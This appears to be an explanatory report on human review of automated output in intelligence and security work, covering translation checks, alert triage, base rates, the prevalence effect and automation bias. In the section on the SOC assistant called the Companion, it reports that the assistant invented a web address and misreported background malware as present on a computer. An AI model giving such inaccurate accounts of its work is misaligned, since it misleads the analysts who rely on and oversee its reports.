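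Back-translation has a poor reputation among researchers because translating back into English can introduce errors even when the Chinese is correct, or turn a wrong Chinese word into the right English one and hide the mistake. Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2021 hotel-booking experiment in which back-translations made people more confident in their messages without improving the translations. The physicians had stronger reasons to look for differences, and they knew enough medicine to judge which ones mattered.

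### Four kinds of feedback compared

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared four aids in a less specialised setting. The 72 English speakers whose answers they analysed knew little or no Spanish. Each read 20 pieces of official advice about COVID-19 with Spanish translations, and decided whether to share each one with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or have a bilingual person review it first. Half of the translations were good enough to share. The researchers had planted errors in the rest. Participants decided once alone and once with one of these aids:

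- Highlights on the Spanish text, from quality estimation software.
- A short written assessment of the translation by a language model.
- A back-translation.
- A table of questions about the English original, with one answer taken from the original and another from the back-translation. Colours showed whether the answers matched.

For the message about the pumps, such a table might list the question "How many pumps will arrive?" with the answers 40 and 400 side by side.

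The researchers measured over-reliance by counting the cases in which people abandoned a correct decision after seeing the aid. The next table shows these cases as a share of all decisions.

| Aid | Correct decisions before | Correct decisions after | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| Written assessment | 63.4% | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 7.2% |
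| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 7.8% |

Highlights did not produce a statistically significant improvement, but the other three aids did. People who could not read Spanish had little use for a highlighted Spanish word. The written assessments were easy to read, but people had no way to check them. The assessments caused the most changes from right to wrong, yet participants rated them as helpful as back-translations and question tables.

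With a written assessment, people switched from sharing a good translation to holding it back in 31 cases, against 10 with back-translation. They switched from holding back a bad translation to sharing it in 17 cases, against 16. The extra errors with written assessments were therefore mostly false rejections, which take up some of a bilingual reviewer's time but are less dangerous than sharing a bad translation.

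Participants without an aid caught 51% of the bad translations and rejected 27% of the good ones.

| Aid | Bad translations caught | Good translations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 55% | 25% |
| Written assessment | 68% | 29% |
| Back-translation | 62% | 20% |
| Question table | 69% | 15% |

If a system got 10% of its translations wrong and reviewers performed as they did here, the residual error rate would be 6.9% for unaided reviewers and 3.9% for those with question tables. Even with the best aid, people would still share nearly a third of the bad translations.

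Ki and colleagues had no group that decided again without an aid, so some of the gain may have come from reading each translation a second time. This is less of a problem for comparisons between aids. Question tables led to significantly more correct decisions than highlights or written assessments, though their lead over back-translations could be due to chance.

### Which warnings would suit an analyst

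The physicians and the people sharing health advice could read the original but not the translation. A scanning analyst can read only the translation, so a back-translation into Persian would not help. An agency could adapt the question table by taking one answer from each of two English translations. The analyst would then see "40" next to "400" without comparing two long texts. Somebody would need to test this on analysts first.

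An analyst scanning speech transcripts might benefit more from a confidence score for the whole recording than from flags on single words. All nine speech recognisers tested in 2025 tended to give higher average confidence to transcripts with fewer errors, and for most of them this relationship was fairly strong. An average score cannot show which word is wrong, but the analyst could not have corrected the word anyway. The analyst can use the score to help decide which recordings to send to a linguist, even if the transcript seems to contain nothing of interest.

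A language analyst who understands the recording can make better use of word-level flags, since replaying a couple of seconds usually settles whether a word is right. But they may skip the unflagged words. Highlights had mixed results even for the professional translators in the Italian and Dutch experiment, who could check every mark against the original. Software could instead mark every number, name and negation, regardless of confidence score, and the analyst could listen to each one. This would catch a high-confidence "fourteen" where the speaker said "forty", but it would miss a "not" that the recogniser had dropped, because there would be no word to mark.

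## Alert triage, rare threats and discarded items

A linguist can correct the message about the pumps only if a program has picked it out and a reviewer has passed it on. When the program raises alerts, the reviewer does alert triage, deciding which automated warnings to investigate and which to dismiss. This is hard mainly because the messages an agency wants are rare.

### Why nearly all alerts are false

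A hypothetical detector scans a million messages, of which 100 are relevant. It flags 95% of the relevant messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it raises 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, or 10,094 in all. Its precision, the share of alerts that are true, is 0.94%. At two minutes per alert, a reviewer needs about 336 hours to check them all, which is more than eight weeks of full-time work, or about three and a half hours for each relevant message flagged.

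These figures follow from the base rate, which is how common relevant messages are among all messages. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of relevant messages the detector flags and *f* the share of irrelevant messages it flags, then

precision = *bs* / [*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

Here *b* is 0.0001. Irrelevant messages outnumber relevant ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small *f* produces many false alerts. Even if the detector found every relevant message, its precision would be only 0.99%. If the original detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of irrelevant messages instead of 1%, its precision would rise to 8.7%, and the reviewer would need about 36 hours. On a test set in which half the messages were relevant, the original detector would have a precision of 99%, so an agency that bought it because of such a test would get far more false alerts than it expected.

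In the terms used earlier, a false alert is a machine error, and dismissing a true alert is a false rejection. In alert triage, a false rejection usually means the message is lost for good.

### How rarity changes a reviewer's decisions

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions, distinguishes a reviewer's sensitivity from their response threshold. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell relevant messages from irrelevant ones, and the response threshold is how much evidence they want before calling a message relevant. Both affect how many true alerts the reviewer dismisses.

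The theory assumes that each message gives the reviewer an impression of some strength. This strength varies around an average of 0 for irrelevant messages and around a higher average for relevant ones. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written *d′*. Because the two sets of impressions overlap, any threshold produces some errors. The next table shows what happens to the 10,094 alerts if *d′* is 2 and both sets follow a bell curve.

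| Threshold | True alerts forwarded (of 95) | False alerts forwarded (of 9,999) | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80 | 1,586 | 1,601 |
| 2.2 | 40 | 139 | 194 |
| 3.3 | 9 | 5 | 91 |

The reviewer is equally good at telling relevant messages from irrelevant ones in all three rows. The strictest threshold produces the fewest wrong decisions of the three, and no other threshold would produce noticeably fewer, but with it the reviewer misses 86 of the 95 relevant messages. Someone who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.1% of the time. An agency that judges its reviewers by the share of decisions they get right therefore encourages them to dismiss nearly everything. If missing a relevant message does 100 times as much harm as forwarding an irrelevant one, the best threshold is about 1.

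A reviewer who has just opened a hundred false alerts expects the next one to be false too. Experiments suggest that this expectation makes people demand more evidence, even though reviewers don't calculate a threshold.

### Experiments on rare targets

In visual search experiments, people look for a target among other objects, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to what psychologists call the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, with *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. In their simulated baggage check, the miss rate was about four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

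*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out whether rarity makes people worse at telling targets from other objects (lower sensitivity) or more ready to answer that there is no target (a stricter threshold). Each comparison paired a condition with targets in 1% to 30% of trials with one that had targets in 40% to 60%. When targets were rare, people's thresholds were stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which could easily be chance.

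People may also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. One leading account adds a second threshold, for how long a person searches before giving up. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the misses in their 60-person experiment to mind wandering.

Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which rarity alone raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. At those rates, a reviewer would dismiss 28 to 38 of the hypothetical detector's 95 true alerts, while the detector missed only five relevant messages. Helping the reviewer would then do much more good than improving the detector's 95% detection rate.

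The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which often means that small studies with weak results went unpublished. Fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the experiments used targets in 2% to 5% of trials, and very few went below 1%, where the invented detector's alerts would fall. Experience does not seem to protect people from the effect, since Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

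Feedback matters more. In many of these experiments, people learned after every trial whether they had been right, so when targets were rare, they were repeatedly told that there was nothing to find. The shift in threshold was 0.97 standard deviations larger in experiments with such feedback than in those without any, though the interval is wide (0.08 to 1.86). In separate experiments on road hazards and cancer cells, the shift disappeared when people received no feedback. When people sort items into categories without feedback, they may even start counting more borderline cases as members of a category that has become rare.

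Scanning analysts get little feedback, so the laboratory figures may be too pessimistic for them. But people who investigate security alerts often find a harmless cause within minutes. This works much like feedback after every trial, and nearly all of it shows that the alert was false.

### Rare attacks by email

*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested the prevalence effect in simulated office work, which is closer to reading messages than searching pictures for weapons is. Each participant handled 300 emails containing sensitive personal information, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so each halving of the rate reduced accuracy by about the same amount. Each person in the 1% condition saw only three attacks, so individual scores mean little,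 but the pattern across the groups matches the results from visual search.

The more attacks the software removes, the worse people get at spotting those that remain, which Sawyer and Hancock call a "prevalence paradox". Better software is still usually worth having. Suppose a filter lets through 50 attacks and staff miss 10% of them, so five succeed. A better filter lets through ten, but staff now miss 30%, so three succeed. The better filter cuts the number of attacks reaching staff by 80%, but the number that succeed by only 40%. More attacks would succeed with the better filter only if the miss rate rose more than fivefold. Sawyer and Hancock also consider the possibility of deliberately making an adversary's operators worse at spotting attacks in this way, so that an attack exploits the operators instead of the software.

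Remedies have been disappointing. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as expected from a looser threshold. In the table above, a reviewer who moves from a threshold of 2.2 to 1 saves another 40 relevant messages and sends the linguists another 1,447 irrelevant ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known targets to the ordinary cases was no better than having two people screen every case.

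### Alerts in security operations centres

Intelligence agencies publish almost nothing about how their staff handle alerts. More evidence comes from security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's computers and networks for intruders. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts that network monitoring software raised at an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's team of nine faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. At two minutes each, even 24,000 alerts would take 800 hours, so the team could not have examined them all. From 2020, software dealt with some alerts automatically.

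Only 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack. At least 27% came from attacks that failed, and 49% were benign triggers, alerts that correctly match a rule but have a harmless explanation. An analyst in another study gave the example of a furniture seller whose sales of a "drop table" set off an alarm because the same words form a database command that deletes data. Similarly, a keyword list that includes "pump" will flag harmless messages to plumbers.

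A precision of 0.01% is not directly comparable with the invented detector's 0.94%. One successful attack on the supercomputing centre set off about 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of them of the same type. An analyst could dismiss most of these and still discover the attack. The Iranian engineer's text might raise only one alert, and a reviewer who dismissed that alert would not get another.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The interviews predate the use of language models in this work, but they show how analysts came to see their alerts. The figure in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. The paper concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers, so a high rate of "false positives" did not necessarily mean that the software was faulty. Survey answers varied widely. One person found a real threat in one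 of every 100 alerts investigated, while another found 50 in 200. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and two disagreed.

An analyst has to know the organisation to recognise a benign trigger. One team investigated a surge of unusual network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool nobody had told them about. Companies that monitor other firms' networks sometimes cannot see the customer's network diagrams. Their analysts also fear fines or looking incompetent, so they tend to report anything doubtful to the customer, who then has to sort through the reports.

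### Ignored warnings

Someone who gets too many false alarms may start to ignore all alarms, which researchers call alert fatigue. Alahmadi and colleagues cite the theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. Detection software that Target had bought for $1.6 million raised an alarm about the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed it to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The software could have deleted the malware by itself, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common, because teams that see many false alarms do not trust the software to act alone. They suggest that false alarms may also have made the Minneapolis team sceptical of this one, but they do not establish this.

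Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* describes a survey in which respondents said that 62% of security alerts were ignored, and 71% of respondents worried every week about missing an attack. The survey was by Vectra, which sells detection software and so has an interest in such results. Ignoring an alert is sometimes sensible, and the harm depends on which alerts people ignore. If the reviewer in the worked case skipped 62% of the alerts at random, 59 of the 95 relevant messages would go unread. The loss could be much smaller if the detector ranked its alerts well and the reviewer skipped the bottom 62%.

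Reviewers' complaints about false alarms do not reveal how often they dismiss true ones.

### How well analysts judge real alerts

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe. The analysts had 30 minutes to judge six cases from their own workplace and explain each decision, using their normal tools but no AI. The researchers had checked the cause of each case against the SOC's incident records.

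The twelve analysts each judged six cases and made the right decision 60 times out of 72, or 83%. Two of the cases were real threats, one a computer trying to contact a server that controls malware and the other a malicious script. Nine analysts recognised the first and ten recognised the second, which makes 19 correct answers out of 24, or 79%. One of the five misses was a blank answer. At that rate, the reviewer in the worked case would miss about 20 of the 95 true alerts. Analysts may well catch a smaller share in daily work, because a third of the test cases were real threats, whereas an analyst at the supercomputing centre could see thousands of alerts without a real one. The estimate is also based on only twelve people and two threats.

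Only 22 of the 72 answers combined the right decision with a correct explanation. In one case, a rule written for software developers had set off a false alarm. Eleven analysts correctly called it false, but only one explained why, and some admitted that the activity had just felt normal. That feeling may come from useful experience, but it will fail if an attacker makes the activity look normal, and it leaves a colleague who checks the decision later with no reasoning to review.

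Several analysts complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the company's equipment database. The best performers compared several log entries with the database. One of the weakest was very confident and finished in 18 minutes without looking at the details. Analysts with more experience or confidence did not reliably give better explanations.

### Triage with a language model

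A language model could collect the evidence that these analysts failed to find. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly used it to understand what they were looking at, and about 31% of the questions were about what a computer command meant. They preferred evidence and context to a verdict, according to *AI cybersecurity study*, an account by CSIRO, the Australian research agency that took part.

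For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. Most were happy to have language models write reports and summarise news of threats, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Their main complaint about older software was false alarms, but with language models they mainly feared that people would rely on the model and overlook real attacks. Many still expected to adopt the models because of pressure from competitors.

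These are opinions, but a field study from the same year has some data on what analysts do. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an assistant called the Companion for the SOC of a large university where two of the researchers had worked as analysts. Given an alert, the Companion searches the logs, looks up suspicious addresses, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts between late April and the end of July 2026. They chose which alerts to give it and could ignore its report.

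The analysts kept at least part of the draft's text in 98 reports (91%), but kept its verdict in only 72 (67%). The next table, calculated from the published totals, shows what happened to each kind of verdict.

| Companion's verdict | Alerts | Analyst agreed | Analyst judged it less serious | Analyst judged it more serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | – |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 |
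| Benign | 38 | 38 | – | 0 |

Banstola and colleagues see the changed verdicts as a sign that analysts did not trust the Companion blindly. This reading is fair for cases where the Companion was too cautious. Of the 26 uncertain verdicts that analysts changed to benign, 15 involved the same type of network connection, which looks suspicious in general but is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. Analysts knew how common these connections were there, information the Companion lacked. Of the seven alerts that analysts changed from malicious to benign, the researchers considered one a clear error by the Companion and the other six matters of judgment.

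Analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts (bottom row), which bears on what the practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' study feared. All 38 may have been correct, since most alerts are harmless. But if the Companion dismissed a real attack, the analysts missed it, and the study could not have revealed the mistake because nobody investigated the alerts independently. In 34 of their 36 changes, analysts rated the alert as less serious than the Companion had. Either good local knowledge or an overly strict threshold would produce that pattern. To find out which, an organisation could give some of the "benign" alerts to analysts who have not seen the Companion's draft.

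Analysts used the Companion on three alerts in the four weeks before the researchers added screenshots of the web pages and log searches behind each claim, and on 105 in the nine weeks after. A screenshot lets the analyst confirm that a search result is real, because the model writes text but cannot produce the image, but it does not show whether the result is relevant. In its one clear error, the Companion looked up real malware that the alert mentioned only as background, and reported it as though it were on the computer in question. In another case it invented a web address, which an analyst discovered by asking where the address had come from. Analysts sent follow-up messages on only 17 of the 108 alerts.

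The three heaviest users thought the Companion saved them 30% to 50% of their time, though they were relying on their own estimates of how long the work used to take. One of them said towards the end, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

Other developers are building agents that would decide on their own whether to close an alert or pass it on. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces a test of such agents. Each agent starts from one alert and searches a live log system for evidence. If an agent closes an alert and nobody checks the decision, that alert becomes another discarded item that no reviewer sees.

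### What the detector discards

The hypothetical detector raised 10,094 alerts and discarded the other 989,906 messages, including five relevant ones. We know about those five only because the example specifies them. A real agency would not have read the discarded messages, so it would not know whether any were relevant.

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) argues that this problem differs from automation bias because a person cannot weigh an option that the software never displays. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer, writes mainly about targeting and describes a training exercise in which software monitored a hotel's cameras. The software gave low priority to the feed that showed a disguised man leaving by a side door. An analyst went back through the footage only after another sensor suggested that the man had left, and recognised him by his walk. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates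 how a source of information that does not depend on the detector can reveal a miss.

The supercomputing centre's reports on successful attacks were such a source. Yang and colleagues compared 11 of these attacks with the network alerts and found that the alerts could not have revealed four of them. The comparison covers only attacks that somebody discovered, so the true share of misses may be higher.

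An agency without independent reports can read a random sample of what the detector discards. Suppose a linguist reads 300 discarded messages and finds nothing relevant. If a share *q* of the discarded messages were relevant, the chance of drawing 300 irrelevant ones in a row would be

(1 − *q*)^300

If an agency reads about 300 randomly chosen messages from the discarded pile and finds none relevant, it can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the pile is relevant. If the share were 1%, a sample of that size would have only about a 5% chance of containing no relevant messages, and a higher share would make that chance smaller. For other sample sizes, the limit when none are relevant is roughly 3 divided by the number of messages read.

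The 1% limit applies to the share of discarded messages that are relevant, not to the share of relevant messages that the detector misses. One percent of the 989,906 discarded messages is about 9,900, while the detector found 95 relevant messages. The sample is therefore compatible with a perfect detector and also with one that misses 99% of all relevant messages.

| Discarded messages read, none relevant | Reading time at two minutes each | Relevant messages the pile could still hold |
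|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 hours | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 100 hours | 990 |
| 60,000 | 2,000 hours | 50 |

To show that the detector missed no more than 50 relevant messages, the linguist has to read about 60,000 discarded ones, which takes six times as long as reviewing all the alerts. Even then, the agency could claim only that the detector finds at least 95 of 145 relevant messages, or 66%. There is also a 27% chance that a sample of this size would include at least one of the five relevant messages the detector missed. If it included exactly one, the upper limit on missed messages would rise from 50 to about 78.

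The calculation assumes that the reader recognises every relevant message in the sample. Relevant messages are far rarer in the discarded pile than among the alerts, so the prevalence effect may be at its worst here. If the reader overlooks 35% of the relevant messages in the sample, the limit for 60,000 messages rises from 50 to about 76. The reader should also read the messages in the original language, because a mistranslation that causes the detector to miss a message could also mislead the reader.

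The same limits apply to alerts that an AI assistant closes. Even if other analysts reopened the 38 alerts that the Companion called benign and found no attack, nearly 8% of its benign verdicts in general could still be wrong.

If the detector gives each message a score, an agency can use its reading time better by checking discarded messages that scored just below the cut-off. These are the most likely to be relevant, so reading several hundred of them may turn up misses that a random sample would not. But a relevant message can also score close to zero because the writer used a code word the detector doesn't recognize, and reviewers can find it only if their sample includes low-scoring messages.

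An agency can also test the detector by planting known relevant messages in the stream. If the detector flags all of 60 planted messages, the agency can be 95% confident that the detector finds at least 95% of messages like them. This takes 60 messages instead of 60,000 because every planted message tests the detector, whereas almost every message in the discarded pile is irrelevant. But staff can plant only the kinds of message they have thought of, so the agency also needs some random sampling.

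### When reviewers' choices train the machine

Developers often train a detector on reviewers' past decisions, so the detector reproduces their mistakes. Suppose the reviewer in the worked case wrongly dismisses 33 of the 95 true alerts. If the developers label every dismissed message as irrelevant, the next version will tend to discard messages like those 33 before anybody sees them. Its precision might appear to improve, since reviewers would dismiss fewer of its alerts. The five messages that the first version discarded would not help correct the detector, because nobody had labelled them.

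*The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (2023) describes a similar loop in software that recommends reports to analysts. The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, which helped develop the transcript tools described earlier, has challenged researchers to produce a daily summary tailored to each person in the intelligence community. Such a program has to guess which reports are relevant, and commercial recommendation systems mostly guess from behaviour such as clicks.

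Clicks depend partly on where a report appears. In an invented example, two reports are equally useful, but 30% of analysts open whatever is at the top of the list and 10% open whatever is second. After 100 analysts have seen the list, the top report has 30 clicks and the second has 10. A program that ranks by clicks will rate the top report three times as useful and keep it at the top, where it gets even more clicks. Developers can correct for this by dividing each report's clicks by the usual click rate for its position. Here 30/0.3 and 10/0.1 both equal 100, so the reports get equal scores. This correction doesn't work for reports that no analyst saw, because they have no clicks to adjust.

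Changes in the analysts themselves are harder to correct for. If reading about a subject makes analysts more interested in it, they will click on more reports about it, and the program will show them more. Simulations of recommendation systems often produce this narrowing of interests, but they usually assume that people come to prefer what they have already seen. Nobody seems to have measured the effect inside an intelligence agency.

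The loop could also affect what an agency collects. Analysts help decide where to look next, so if a program has shown them mostly reports about one smuggling network, they may ask for more collection on that network and less on others. The new reports will then seem to confirm that the network is important. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* compares this with a former intelligence officer's account of the period before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which policymakers kept asking the agencies to look into the same subjects, and the many resulting reports made those subjects seem a bigger part of the problem than they were.

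Letting analysts adjust the program's settings would probably not be enough, because few people use such controls and analysts may not notice that their view has narrowed. The article instead recommends that people rate a sample of the program's selections against the intelligence community's existing standards for analysis, separately from any record of clicks. Developers could use the ratings to check the program's average performance, or train a model to predict ratings and rank reports by those predictions. Skilled raters are expensive, so there would be few ratings compared with clicks.

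Raters who see only what the program selected cannot tell what it left out. They would also need to read a random sample of the reports it ranked low. This would also give the developers examples of relevant material that the program had not selected.

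## Automation bias and workload

Automation bias causes commission errors, in which people act on a machine's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss problems the machine fails to flag. Much of the evidence on both comes from aviation, where pilots depend on computers to monitor the instruments.

### The flight simulator experiment

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students did a simplified version of a pilot's job on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. The eight sessions lasted about eight minutes each and included 100 such events in total.

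Half of the students had an automated aid that reported events and gave instructions for responding to them. It missed six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right. The students could have caught every failure by checking the rest of the screen.

| Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
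|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The figure of 6.0 is calculated from the published totals. For the six silent events, the researchers counted any response as correct, even pressing the wrong button, because they wanted to know only whether students had noticed the event.

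Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed these 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter of those with the aid followed all six.

The students still did better overall with the aid. It prevented about 11 errors and caused about six, so it was worth having if all errors do equal harm. If an error it caused did more than 1.8 times as much harm as one it prevented, the students would have been better off without it. The aid failed on 12% of events, and if the students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the benefit would have disappeared at a failure rate of about 20%.

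The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Those who thought it gave wrong instructions more often did follow fewer of them. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. However, they reported this feeling in a questionnaire afterwards and may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

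Professional pilots make commission errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Almost all of them shut down an engine anyway, although they later wrote that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

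Pilots may not realise that they have skipped a check. In another experiment, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. An analyst's sincere statement that they checked a translation is therefore weak evidence that they did.

### What other tasks do to monitoring

The students in the simulator were busy with the joystick, which probably contributed to their errors. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people who had other tasks to do at the same time were poor at noticing when a reliable automated monitoring system failed. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. The researchers called the poor monitoring "complacency", but the participants were evidently capable of doing better.

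Automation may not free as much attention as its buyers expect. The students in Skitka's study found the work equally difficult with and without the aid, and those who had it were no better at keeping the symbol on the target. If an agency introduces AI to relieve its analysts and then gives them more to do, they could end up just as busy and monitor less well.

Workload also lowers the catch rate through simple lack of time. Suppose an analyst has six hours to review 60 translations, a proper check takes six minutes, and each check has an 80% chance of catching an error. The analyst can check everything and catches 80% of the errors. With 120 translations, there is time to check only half, so the catch rate falls to 40%. With 240 it falls to 20%, although the analyst is as careful and skilled as before. For *n* items and *T* minutes, where each check takes *t* minutes and catches a share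 *c* of errors,

catch rate = *c* × *T*/(*nt*)

as long as there is not enough time to check everything. The formula assumes that the analyst picks items at random. Someone who knows which items are most likely to be wrong can do better, and someone who hurries every check may do worse.

### When a check is worth the time

Accepting a machine's output without checking it is sometimes the right decision, because the time might be better spent on something else. Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong and *L* the harm from an uncaught error, expressed in minutes of work. Let *K* be the cost in minutes of wrongly rejecting a sound output, which happens to a share *r* of them. A check is worthwhile if

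*pcL* > *t* + (1 − *p*)*rK*

The left side is the average harm the check prevents, and the right side is the time the check takes plus the average loss from rejecting good work.

In an invented example, 5% of translations are wrong, and each uncaught error wastes 500 minutes. A check takes five minutes and catches 60% of errors, but the reviewer also wrongly rejects 5% of sound translations, which wastes 20 minutes each time. On average, the check saves 15 minutes per translation and uses about six, including the time lost to wrong rejections, so the reviewer should make it. If a better system gets only 1% of translations wrong, the same check saves three minutes and still uses about six. The check saves time overall only when more than about 2% of translations are wrong.

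Suppose an older system gets 50 of 1,000 translations wrong and a reviewer misses 20 of those errors. A newer system gets only ten wrong, so the reviewer stops checking and all ten get through. The reviewer's catch rate has fallen from 60% to zero, but the reviewer passes on fewer errors. A low catch rate is therefore not enough to prove automation bias, which means checking less than the likely harm from errors justifies.

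Whether a check is worth making also depends on how the agency will use the output. If an error in a report would create 5,000 minutes of extra work, checking the better system's output saves 30 minutes on average and is well worth doing. The rule against reporting straight from machine translation is consistent with this calculation.

Reviewers may check too little even if they make this calculation sensibly. They seldom find out about the errors they accept, so they may overestimate the machine's reliability. They also spend their own time on checks, while other people suffer the harm from missed errors. An analyst whose manager counts only the number of items cleared might give that harm a tenth of its true weight. The 15 minutes saved in the first example would then seem like 1.5 minutes, and the analyst would skip a check that the agency wants. Telling the analyst about automation bias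 would not help much if the manager kept counting only cleared items.

The simulator experiment is good evidence of bias because checking took so little effort. The gauges were on the same screen as the aid's instructions, and the students knew which to believe if the two conflicted. An analyst who would need half an hour and a linguist's help to check a sentence has a much better reason for not checking it.

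### Knowledge of AI and reliance on it

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, going by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

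Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, people with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot use it more sensibly.

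The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it appears, because it counts changed answers, not mistakes. Changing an answer is correct if the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Also, only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the top end of the curve depends on few people.

Participants also did barely better than chance at the task. In five practice rounds with no time limit, they got an average of 2.65 right, when guessing would give 2.5. A person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, and participants had no way of knowing that the advice would be wrong half the time. Participants seem to have taken their own ability into account to some extent. Those who got every practice round right later changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

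Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of good decisions about whether to accept AI advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. But the researchers did not teach anyone about AI, so people with more AI background may have decided better for other reasons, such as education.

### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

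| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer when the source was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the source was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

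The adjusted figures allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians). The last two rows, which cover advice from both AI and human analysts, are also encouraging, because cadets paid attention to how well tested the source was, while civilians hardly did.

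Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Their model gives little support to the part about AI. Cadets knew much more about AI than the civilians did, but once the model controlled for group, knowledge and experience of AI had no detectable effect on following wrong advice.

The cadets could also do the task, while the civilians' practice scores were no better than chance. Someone who recognises the aircraft has a reason to reject wrong advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure ability only roughly, so some of the gap may still come from skill. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets all attended an American military academy and took the test in 2025, while the civilians came from nine countries and took it in 2022.

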